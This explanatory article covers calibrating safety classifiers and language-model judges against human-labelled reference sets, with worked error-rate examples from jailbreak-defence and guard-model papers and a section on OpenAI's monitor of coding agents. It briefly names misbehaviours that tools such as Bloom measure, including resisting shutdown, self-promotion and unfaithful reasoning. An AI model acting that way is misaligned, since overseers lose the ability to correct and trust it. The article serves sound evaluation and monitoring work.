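# Calibrating Learned Safety Classifiers Against Human-Labelled Reference Sets

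## What does it mean to calibrate a classifier against human labels?

A safety classifier is a learned system that reads a text, usually a chatbot's reply or a record of an AI agent's actions, and gives it a score or a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Some classifiers are guard models, which are trained specifically for this task. Others are language-model judges (also called autograders), which are general language models given a prompt that describes what to look for. Both kinds make mistakes, and calibrating a classifier against human labels means measuring those mistakes. People label a collection of items, called the reference set, the classifier labels the same items, and an analyst counts where the two agree and disagree. The human label that the analyst treats as correct for an item is its reference label.

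A developer can use the error rates to decide whether the classifier is good enough for a given job, and sometimes to correct the counts it produces. The standard depends heavily on the job.

### What the classifiers are for

When a classifier blocks replies, each false alarm refuses a legitimate request. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) lists even that rate, along with a 23% computing overhead, as a limit on deploying the system. In the successor that Anthropic describes in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe of the model's internal activations, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The probe can raise a good many false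 alarms because the stronger classifier rechecks those exchanges, but it must miss few harmful ones because no later stage checks what it lets through.

Other classifiers flag transcripts for people to read. OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, it covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, is the important measure here because it determines how much of the reviewers' time is wasted. Misses are harder to count. OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is some evidence that it missed few cases, but only of behaviour conspicuous enough for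 an employee to notice.

Classifiers also score safety tests and estimate how often a behaviour occurs. A single wrong verdict matters less here, because a false alarm and a miss cancel in the total, but every figure is distorted if one kind of error outnumbers the other. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example with two judges and 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. Judge B has better precision (41% against 32%) and overall accuracy (90% against 85%), but Collot and colleagues prefer judge A for comparing models because it preserves more of any true difference between the models. A team with few reviewers and a long queue of flags might reasonably choose judge B.

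### The classifier as a measuring instrument

Engineers have older terms for the ways an instrument can go wrong, and many of them apply to classifiers. The *Standard Guide for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2017), from the international standards organisation ASTM, defines most of these terms, and a kitchen scale can illustrate them.

- Bias is the difference between an instrument's average reading and the accepted value of the thing it measures. A scale that shows 105 grams on average for a 100-gram brass weight has a bias of 5 grams.
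- Linearity is the property that the bias stays the same across the whole range. A scale that is 5 grams heavy at 100 grams and 60 grams heavy at two kilograms lacks it.
- Repeatability is the closeness of readings when the same person measures the same object several times under the same conditions. A scale that gives 998, 1,004 and 991 grams for one bag of flour within a minute has poor repeatability.
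- Drift is a slow change in the instrument's response, as when the brass weight reads 105 grams in January and 112 in June.

Repeatability is the easiest of these to check in a classifier, since it needs no human labels. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public-sector work, ran one judge, GPT-4o Mini, ten times on each of 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends doing such checks first, including checks with reworded prompts, and comparing a judge with people only if it passes, which makes sense because a judge whose verdicts vary between runs cannot agree closely with human labels. Passing doesn't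 show that the judge is accurate, since it can give the same wrong verdict every time.

Drift takes longer to find. NIST's *Drift*, a handbook page from the US national standards institute, suggests measuring two or more check standards every day for a month or so and plotting the readings. The equivalent for a classifier is to rerun a fixed set of transcripts. This is necessary even when the model's version name stays the same. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) documents drift in a hosted language model under byte-identical requests, within one dated version and with every recorded metadata field constant. Some faults have no counterpart in a kitchen scale. The reliability checks in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) include whether a verdict flips when two answers swap places and whether the software parsed the verdict successfully.

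The comparison with instruments has limits. ASTM wrote its guide for the physical properties of manufactured objects. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2021), a committee draft from the body that maintains the official terms of measurement science, uses "measurement" only for quantities, and calling one response "unsafe" puts it in a category. But the share of unsafe responses in a batch is a quantity, so the instrument vocabulary fits it well.

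### Two meanings of "calibration"

JCGM defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step relates the known values of measurement standards to the instrument's readings, and the second uses that relation to turn a new reading into a result. Both steps include a statement of uncertainty. For a classifier, the human-labelled reference set replaces the standards, and the relation is a table of agreements and errors. Human labels are a weaker reference than a certified brass weight, whose mass can be traced to a shared standard, but ASTM accepts a consensus value from collaborative work as a reference.

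Machine-learning researchers usually use "calibrated" differently, to describe a classifier whose stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 turn out to be positive. A classifier can meet this definition without being able to tell unsafe responses from safe ones. For example, if 37% of the responses in a batch are unsafe, a classifier that gives every response a 0.37 probability of being unsafe matches the frequency exactly. Conversely, a judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gives no probabilities, but an analyst can still calibrate it against human labels. From here on, "calibration" without further qualification means comparison with human reference labels.

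### A worked example

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method for making audio-language models, which take speech as input, refuse harmful requests. They measured success with an automated judge, a version of the language model Mistral-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on human judgements. To check the judge, they had people label 500 responses as safe or unsafe. The annotators did not know which model had produced each response, whether the method had been applied, or what the judge had decided.

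| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Humans: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

Treating "unsafe" as the positive class and the human label as correct, these four counts give all the usual measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of unsafe responses that the judge flagged | 183 / 186 | 98.4% |
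| Specificity | Share of safe responses that the judge left unflagged | 271 / 314 | 86.3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged responses that were unsafe | 183 / 226 | 81.0% |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.984 + 0.863 − 1 | 0.847 |
| Raw agreement | Share of responses with the same label from both | (183 + 271) / 500 | 90.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible | (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) | 0.811 |

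Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, because two labellers who never looked at the responses would still agree on some of them. The humans called 62.8% of the responses safe and the judge called 54.8% safe. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "safe" for 0.628 × 0.548 = 34.4% of the responses and on "unsafe" for 0.372 × 0.452 = 16.8%, a total of 51.2%. The actual agreement exceeds this by 39.6 percentage points out of a possible 48.8, which gives a kappa of 0.811.

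Lin and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 3 in 500, which divides the misses by all the responses. Only 186 of those responses should have been flagged, so the usual false-negative rate is 3 in 186, or 1.6%. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the other 314, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. That is far too high for blocking replies to ordinary users, where 0.38% was already a problem, but the judge may still work well for comparing defences.

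If a share x of a model's responses is truly unsafe, the judge will on average flag a share equal to sensitivity × x plus the false-alarm rate × (1 − x). A true difference of 10 points between two models therefore appears as Youden's J times 10, here about 8.5 points, provided that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, here 0.923, so it ranks judges exactly as J does, on a scale from 0 to 1 where guessing scores 0.5. In 100,000 simulated scenarios, they found the judge that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time when choosing by balanced accuracy, against 67.5% when choosing by plain accuracy. The simulated judges had error rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the advantage among real judges could be larger or smaller.

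The judge flagged 45.2% of the sample as unsafe, while the humans found 37.2% unsafe, so its bias was 8 percentage points. By the same formula, and at the same error rates, the bias would be 13.7 points if none of the responses were unsafe and −1.6 points if all of them were. The judge therefore lacks linearity as a gauge of rates, meaning that its bias changes with the true rate. Lin and colleagues conclude that their published attack success rates are upper bounds. At these error rates, the judge does overstate the rate on average, as long as the true rate is below about 89%.

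Precision, raw agreement and kappa also depend on prevalence, the true share of positive items. If the judge kept its sensitivity and specificity but only 5% of responses were unsafe, its precision would fall from 81% to 27% and its kappa from 0.81 to 0.38. Collot and colleagues object to kappa for this reason and because it measures consistency between two labellers when the aim is accuracy against a reference. A further weakness is that kappa treats the two labellers alike, so nobody could tell from a kappa of 0.811 that false alarms outnumber misses by 14 to 1.

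### How the 500 responses were chosen

Lin and colleagues drew a stratified sample, dividing the responses into groups and sampling from each. The groups covered five models, each with and without the defence, plus two kinds of automated attack on one of the models. The paper does not give the group sizes, which matter because the sample does not look evenly drawn. On Figstep-audio, the only set of harmful requests in the paper with results from all five models, the judge flagged between 5.2% and 51.6% of responses, depending on the model and the defence. The unweighted average over the ten combinations is about 24%, but the judge flagged 45.2% of the validation sample.

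The sample may over-represent the models that complied most often, in which case the error rates mainly describe how the judge performs on those models and may be wrong for the rest. Or Lin and colleagues may have added extra flagged responses to give the annotators more to examine. That would inflate sensitivity and depress specificity, because both depend on the ratio of flagged to unflagged items. Reweighting the table to a flag rate of 24% moves sensitivity to about 96% and specificity to about 94%, and leaves precision at 81%. The published counts don't show which explanation is right, so the sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 86.3% are best read as properties of this sample.

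### Three assumptions

Anyone who uses such a table to interpret new results assumes that the reference labels are right. The 43 disagreements count as false alarms only under that assumption. Lin and colleagues examined all 43 and found one pattern, in which the model clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as prevention advice. This supports the annotators' labels for the disagreements, but it is not evidence about the 454 agreements, where the judge and the humans could have made the same mistake.

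The sample must also match the population it came from in its mix of models and topics and in its share of flagged items. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct a skewed selection.

Finally, the error rates measured on the labelled set must also hold for new items, an assumption known as invariance. Physical calibration has the same requirement, and Phillips, Estler and colleagues stress the conditions under which calibration results for gauges and standards are valid. For language-model judges, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes invariance across contexts the condition for reusing a calibration. The assumption fails in one of Lin and colleagues' own results. Their judge flagged none of the responses that the model Kimi-Audio gave to 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, even with the defence off. If every response had been harmless,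 the judge would still have flagged about 70 at a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, or around 30 at the reweighted rate of about 6%.

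## How is a human-labelled reference set built?

Lin and colleagues' error rates were hard to interpret because their paper leaves out the sizes of the groups they sampled from. Much of what developers can learn from a reference set depends on decisions they make before labelling starts, such as how to sample.

### Writing the policy

Annotators need a written policy that defines the behaviour and settles foreseeable borderline cases. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a large reference set for guard models that handle requests with images. They gave annotators written rules and four labels: "allow", "warn" (help, but with a warning or restriction), "review" (clarify or verify something first) and "refuse". When annotators label a model's answer, they judge the answer itself, so a safe refusal of a harmful request counts as "allow". Without that rule, one annotator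 might label such an exchange harmful because of the request, while another might label it harmless because of the reply. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether a caption or image contained harmful or inappropriate content, which leaves much more to each person's judgement.

The timing of the policy also matters, because a developer who writes it after reading the classifier's mistakes can word it so that some of them no longer count as mistakes, perhaps without noticing. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) addresses a similar problem in comparing a new diagnostic test with an expert panel's criteria. It recommends creating the criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens.

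Policies change over time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest applies the policy in force on the day of measurement and periodically relabels older items to keep the figures comparable.

### Choosing the items

Developers can calculate every measure directly from a random sample, because each kind of item appears in roughly its true proportion. But random sampling can waste labelling effort, since most items in most samples are harmless. Many developers therefore sample according to whether the classifier flagged an item, for instance by taking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items.

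| Items labelled | Precision | Sensitivity and specificity | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Fixed number from each verdict | Direct | After weighting | After weighting |
| Flagged items only | Direct | Unknown | Lower bound only |

The weights come from the flag rate, which costs nothing to measure because the classifier has already scored everything. If *f* is the share of all items that the classifier flags, *p* its precision, and *m* the share of unflagged items that people label positive, then

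sensitivity = *f p* / (*f p* + (1 − *f*) *m*).

The numerator is the share of all items that are positive and flagged. The denominator adds the positives that the classifier missed. If people label only flagged items, *m* is unknown, and the sensitivity could be almost anything. Statisticians call this error verification bias. It arises when the test being evaluated influences which items people check for their true status.

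*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face-recognition benchmarks, shows what a check of flagged items alone can estimate. Reviewers examined suspected overlaps between training and test photographs, sampled from six bands of similarity score. The study weighted each band's precision by its number of flags to get an overall precision, then multiplied that by the flag rate. The result estimates how much overlap the audit correctly found, but it excludes overlaps below the flagging threshold.

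Weighting also matters for plain agreement rates. Poppi and colleagues validated automatic labels on 1,000 pairs of generated captions and images, drawn evenly from the four combinations of safe and unsafe. In the full dataset, those combinations each make up between 8.4% and 52.3% of pairs. The automatic caption labels matched the human majority on 86% of the sample, but the rate for the whole dataset could be from 71% to 95%, depending on which combinations contained the mismatches. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports precision and recall instead of accuracy for this reason. Its validation sample took up to 12 responses from each of six combinations of setting and judge verdict, so accuracy would mostly have reflected those quotas. The quotas don't affect precision within a setting, but recall, the machine-learning name for sensitivity, still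 needs weights.

Other designs put the human effort where the classifier is least certain. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), sampling by a model's stated confidence estimated its overall accuracy with little bias, even though the confidence figures were unreliable. FDA describes another option, in which everyone gets both the new test and a cheaper comparison method, and the reference standard is then applied to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. A developer could do the same with two classifiers. FDA warns that the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity are wrong for such a sample, so the analyst has to adjust for the design. Any of these designs can work as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection, which matters even more when the behaviour is very rare.

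### A balanced sample of 152 responses

*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeMoE-XL, a modified version of Mistral-7B designed to answer risky questions safely without refusing them outright. GPT-4o classified responses as safe or unsafe. To check these classifications, three of the authors labelled 76 responses from each class.

The last two columns below apply the formula above to two flag rates from the paper. GPT-4o flagged 9.2% of SafeMoE-XL's responses as unsafe and 82.6% of the original Mistral-7B's. Each column is calculated as if all 152 responses in the sample came from the corresponding model, since the paper does not break them down by model.

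| Annotator | Called unsafe, of 76 judged safe | Called safe, of 76 judged unsafe | Precision | Unweighted sensitivity | Sensitivity at 9.2% flagged | Sensitivity at 82.6% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 90.8% | 98.6% | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 93.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 80.3% | 95.3% | 67.3% | 99.0% |

As in Lin and colleagues' table, reweighting changes sensitivity but not precision. At the low rate, each miss in the sample represents about ten times as many responses as each flag. Annotator 1's sensitivity of 87.5% depends on a single response out of 76. The 95% interval for that proportion runs from 0.2% to 7.1%, which would put the sensitivity between 56% and 98% even if the precision were known exactly.

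Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the judge is conservative, meaning stricter than people, because the annotators overturned far more "unsafe" verdicts than "safe" ones. That holds for a model whose responses the judge mostly flags, but it is doubtful for SafeMoE-XL. Based on the average of the three annotators, 1,000 of its responses would include about 11 false alarms and 16 misses, so the judge would be slightly lenient overall. The estimate of 16 misses is very rough because it rests on four "unsafe" labels in total, but the sample doesn't show that the judge is stricter than people on this model either.

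### How many positives are enough?

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of positives in the set, not the number of harmless items. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the positives in a random sample.

| Positives labelled | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 500 | 450 | 87.1% to 92.3% |

These intervals use the Wilson score method, which *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, also uses. For an observed share *s* among *n* positives, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

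(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The simpler textbook formula, *s* ± *z* √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), gives nearly the same answer for 500 positives but gives an upper limit of 103% for 20 positives. With either formula, halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many positives. If 8.3% of responses are violations, as in Collot and colleagues' example, a random sample needs about 1,200 responses to contain 100 violations.

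Small checks are common. In one, by He and colleagues, two people audited a language-model judge on 50 answers from each of three benchmarks. The lowest agreement was 40 out of 50, or 80%, with an interval from 67% to 89%.

### Training annotators and keeping them blind

Annotators usually begin with practice items, discuss their mistakes against the policy, and then label a trial batch that experts have already labelled. Dobi and colleagues use their language-model labeller's results only after it meets a minimum standard on items labelled by policy specialists. Human annotators need this kind of test too. Among Hashemzadeh and colleagues' annotators, one overturned 15 "unsafe" verdicts and another only five. A trial batch could have revealed that gap early, but more training would not necessarily have closed it, because careful people can read the same policy differently.

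Authors who label the items themselves know the policy well and spare outsiders from reading harmful material, which was a consideration for Hashemzadeh and colleagues. But authors also have a stake in the result. Poppi and colleagues used 20 independent annotators, with three judging each item and the majority deciding the label.

Annotators should not see the classifier's verdict. Someone who sees "unsafe" beside a borderline response may look for reasons to agree, which would inflate the measured agreement. Under the FDA's definition, a reference standard must not take the new test's outcome into account. In the face-recognition study, reviewers saw the photographs in random order without the similarity score, and could mark a pair as unjudgeable. In the study by He and colleagues, auditors did not know the judge's label, the guard model's decision, or which system had produced the answer.

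In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) validated their guard model's training data by having two annotators check whether the existing labels on 128 items were correct. The annotators agreed with 100% and 99.2% of the labels. He and colleagues' annotators, who labelled items from scratch, agreed with each other 85.5% of the time. Comparing these figures does not isolate the effect of seeing a label, because Huang and colleagues used mostly easier material and two main labels, and another model had already filtered out incoherent cases. Still, checking displayed labels is better for catching obvious mistakes than for finding out what people would have decided unaided.

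### Adjudicating 27,819 labels

*Guarding with Judgment* describes one of the more detailed protocols for settling conflicts between annotators. Two annotators from a pool of five assigned one of the four actions to each of 27,819 items, without seeing each other's choice or using a language model. They agreed on 23,787 items (85.5%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755.

Of the 4,032 disagreements, 1,468 were between "allow" and "warn", and only 82 were between "allow" and "refuse". Grouping the actions into giving help ("allow" or "warn") and withholding it ("review" or "refuse") raises agreement to 91.8%, so part of the disagreement comes from asking labellers to choose between four actions instead of two.

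A language model also assessed every item independently. Its assessment differed from the human label on 932 of the items where the two annotators agreed. He and colleagues sent those items to adjudication along with the 4,032 on which the annotators disagreed, for a total of 4,964. For each one, a sixth person and a second language model each proposed a label. The three annotators who had not labelled the item then voted between the two proposals without knowing which came from the model.

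### Does a model-triggered recheck favour models?

Two people can make the same mistake, and rechecking the items where a model disagrees with both of them is an easy way to find it. But this recheck can raise the model's measured agreement with the reference set and not lower it, because the model disagreed with the reference label on all 932 rechecked items. Nobody rechecked the 22,855 items on which both people and the model agreed, although all three could have been wrong.

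Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. The bias can arise even when the adjudicator is perfect. For example, if a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 items with two possible labels, its true accuracy is 90%. If the human labels are wrong on 40 items, including 10 that the classifier also gets wrong, the two disagree on 120 items and the classifier appears to be 88% accurate. Perfect adjudication of those 120 items corrects 30 human errors and raises the figure to 91%. This is closer to the true accuracy in this example, but it is too high because the 10 shared errors still count as correct.

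The direct effect on He and colleagues' results is probably small. The model-triggered items make up 3.4% of the total, and Appendix A does not give the number of those labels that the vote changed. Their guard model beat the model it was built from by more than 28 points on the main score (Macro-F1, an average over the four actions), and a few relabelled items are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The effect would matter more when comparing models with close scores, especially if one came from the same family as the triggering model or had learned from its outputs.

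One remedy is to mix a random sample of the agreed items in with the disputed ones sent to the adjudicators. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a statistical method for this design. In the example above, the analyst would learn from the sample that about 1% of the agreements were wrong, and could correct for it. Another remedy is to calculate the score from the original labels. The researchers in the joint-infection study investigated disagreements with further tests and published the results, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

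### Holding items back

A developer who reads the classifier's mistakes on the reference set and then rewrites its prompt is fitting the prompt to those items, much as training would. Choosing the best of several finished prompts has a similar effect. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 85% and made independent errors, the best score among them on 100 items would be about 91% by luck. Real prompts tend to fail on the same items, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the final measurement still needs items that weren't used to rewrite or choose the prompt.

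He and colleagues divided their set into 20,126 items for training, 2,419 for choosing between versions of the model, and 5,274 for the final test. They first grouped all the requests, answers, cropped images and edited variants that came from one source, and kept each group in a single part. Otherwise the guard model could have done well on a test item by memorizing a near-duplicate from training. A later search found 118 test items whose question also appeared in the training data. These were mostly generic questions about different images, and no complete case appeared in both parts.

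A hidden test set also becomes less reliable if developers keep consulting it. Pinterest's specialists use the labeller's confirmed mistakes to improve its prompt, which would gradually turn a fixed test set into a training set. Dobi and colleagues therefore refresh their expert-labelled sets and also send people a new random subsample every day, drawn by the same rules as the main measurement. After testing on a day's items, the team can use them to improve the prompt, because the next day's sample will be new.

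## How closely do safety classifiers agree with human labels?

Anthropic found that its best judge ranked transcripts in nearly the same order as people did. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published three months later, found that four other judges did barely better than guessing. Much of the gap comes from which items people labelled, though the judges also differ in quality.

### Forty transcripts from across the range

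Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting shutdown. Language models invent the scenarios and play the user, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

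In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly revised the judge's instructions after reading transcripts and finding mistakes. Once the instructions were final, they hand-scored 40 transcripts chosen from across the range of scores and covering 12 behaviours. Eleven language models then scored the same transcripts.

The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two scorers put items in the same order. If no scores are tied, the formula is

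ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Ties are unavoidable when 40 transcripts share ten possible scores, so in practice tied items get their average rank and the analyst computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks.

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge can have a perfect rank correlation and still get the elicitation rate badly wrong. The example below uses two imaginary judges and five transcripts.

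| Scorer | Scores for five transcripts | Rank correlation with the human | Share scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | | 20% |
| Judge A | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 1.0 | 60% |
| Judge B | 2, 5, 3, 6, 9 | 0.9 | 20% |

Judge A scores everything too high and triples the rate, while Judge B gets the rate right despite swapping two transcripts, neither of them near the threshold. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores as low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed with the human scores most consistently in the low and high bands. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error in the few cases where one scorer gave a low score and the other a high one. Some of those transcripts were full of technical jargon, and the scores for others depended on how to interpret a borderline behaviour.

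Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the hand scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. A chart Anthropic published with the tool shows 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B.

With only forty transcripts, the correlations are quite uncertain. The usual way to get an interval is to convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For a correlation of 0.86, *z* is 1.29 and the standard error is 0.164. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.92. This is rough because the formula was designed for ordinary correlations, and a common adjustment for ranks widens the interval to about 0.72 to 0.93. For GPT-OSS-120B, the unadjusted interval is −0.08 to 0.51, so its scores could have been unrelated to the human ones.

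Gupta and colleagues' choice of transcripts probably raised all of these correlations. Their sample covered the whole range of scores, so it contained many pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as a transcript that deserves a 1 and one that deserves a 9. In a typical batch, most transcripts may score 1 or 2. Suppose the human scores in the sample, treated as ordinary numbers, had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, about what an even spread from 1 to 10 gives. If the judge's random errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.86 would drop to about 0.57 in a batch with a standard deviation of 1.2.

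The comparison between judges also favours the two winners, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Gupta and colleagues say these models probably did best partly because the team had refined the prompts using the two models' failures. The hand scoring came after that refinement, so 0.86 is still a reasonable estimate of Opus 4.1's correlation with the human scores when it uses those prompts. But GPT-5 might have done much better with prompts revised around its own mistakes. The post gives no correlation between two human scorers, so it is also hard to judge how good 0.86 is.

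### Repeat scores and altered models

Gupta and colleagues also had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores almost never changed. Sonnet 4's were the most consistent, but they correlated less with the hand scores than those of Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly in tests of self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, and the variation grew with the average score.

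Another test needed no hand scores. The team wrote instructions that made Claude models show one of ten odd behaviours, such as treating inanimate objects as having moral worth, and hid those instructions from the judge. They ran 50 scenarios on each altered model and 50 on its normal counterpart, and repeated this three times. Bloom clearly separated the two models in nine of the ten cases. For the behaviour involving inanimate objects, the elicitation rate rose from near zero in the normal model to around 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion. The team read those transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

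This is good evidence that the whole tool, including its scenarios, can detect a large difference between models. It is weaker evidence that the judge is accurate, because even a judge with a Youden's J of only 0.5 would reduce a true gap of 70 points to 35, which is still obvious.

### Responses that another classifier had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges in jailbreak research, which usually measures the attack success rate. An attack on a request counts as a success if a judge flags at least one of the model's responses as harmful. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four openly available models using five methods. The methods ranged from asking directly to automated approaches that reworded the request or made thousands of slightly altered attempts.

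The StrongREJECT classifier scored all the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged, because nearly all the others were refusals or irrelevant text and labelling them would have used up the budget. The annotators used a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, with 3 and above counting as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 responses, and annotators hired through a labelling company labelled another 4,272 after passing a ten-item quiz. When the team reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' assignments, it agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

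Some of the paper's figures conflict. The two batches add up to 6,642 labels, which matches the abstract, but another passage gives 6,442. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which swaps the percentages. The counts are more believable than the percentages because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of the five-level scale, so the top three levels can hold at most 60% of the responses, not 78%. Based on the counts, StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled responses was about 22%.

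Four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) then labelled the same responses. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier scored 45% for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for responses from the larger Gemma-27B. The researchers report the average accuracy over all judges and requests as 57% in the text but 53% in a figure caption.

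Moving the judges' thresholds would not have helped much. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

### Why filtered items look so hard

These accuracies apply only to the balanced subset, not to ordinary traffic or to all the responses in the experiment. StrongREJECT had flagged every response in that subset, so it would have scored exactly 50% there regardless of its overall accuracy. Any judge that makes similar mistakes would also score close to 50%.

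For example, suppose two classifiers, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, screen 10,000 responses, of which 300 are harmful. The first flags 270 harmful responses and 970 harmless ones, so its precision is 22%, as in the study. Suppose the second repeats 70% of those false alarms.

| Second classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 responses | 90% | 90% | 90% |
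| The 1,240 that the first classifier flagged | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The second classifier is the same in both rows. Selection has this effect only if the two classifiers share mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the second classifier's specificity among the flagged responses would still be 90%. So either the four judges share many of StrongREJECT's false alarms or they are poor at judging these models' responses in general, and we can't tell which from labels for flagged responses alone. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm, since the judges came from separate projects and the annotators counted partial compliance with disclaimers as harmful.

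For jailbreak research, the flagged responses are still the right ones to examine, because researchers count them as successes. False alarms become more likely as an attack makes more attempts, and one of the five methods made up to 10,000 per request. If a judge has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response, an attack that makes all 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being counted as a success even if the model never produces anything harmful.

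*A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. In the paper's opening example, the method that relies on many attempts drops from the highest success rate to the lowest. To illustrate with made-up numbers, an attack with an 80% success rate and 20% precision would fall to 16%, while one with a 50% success rate and 60% precision would fall to 30%. The adjustment removes false alarms but does not add harmful responses that the judge missed, which this study could not count.

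The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring a success. At a precision of 22%, a single flagged response is probably a false alarm, but ten independent ones would include at least one harmful response about 92% of the time. The actual figure is likely to be lower, because a judge often makes the same mistake on different responses to the same request.

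### Agreement among judges

Using several judges and trusting their consensus might seem a cheap alternative to human labels. To test this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* defines a concordance score. If a share *p* of the judges call a response harmful, the score is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The researchers scored how much the judges agreed with each other. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The researchers averaged this score for each request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

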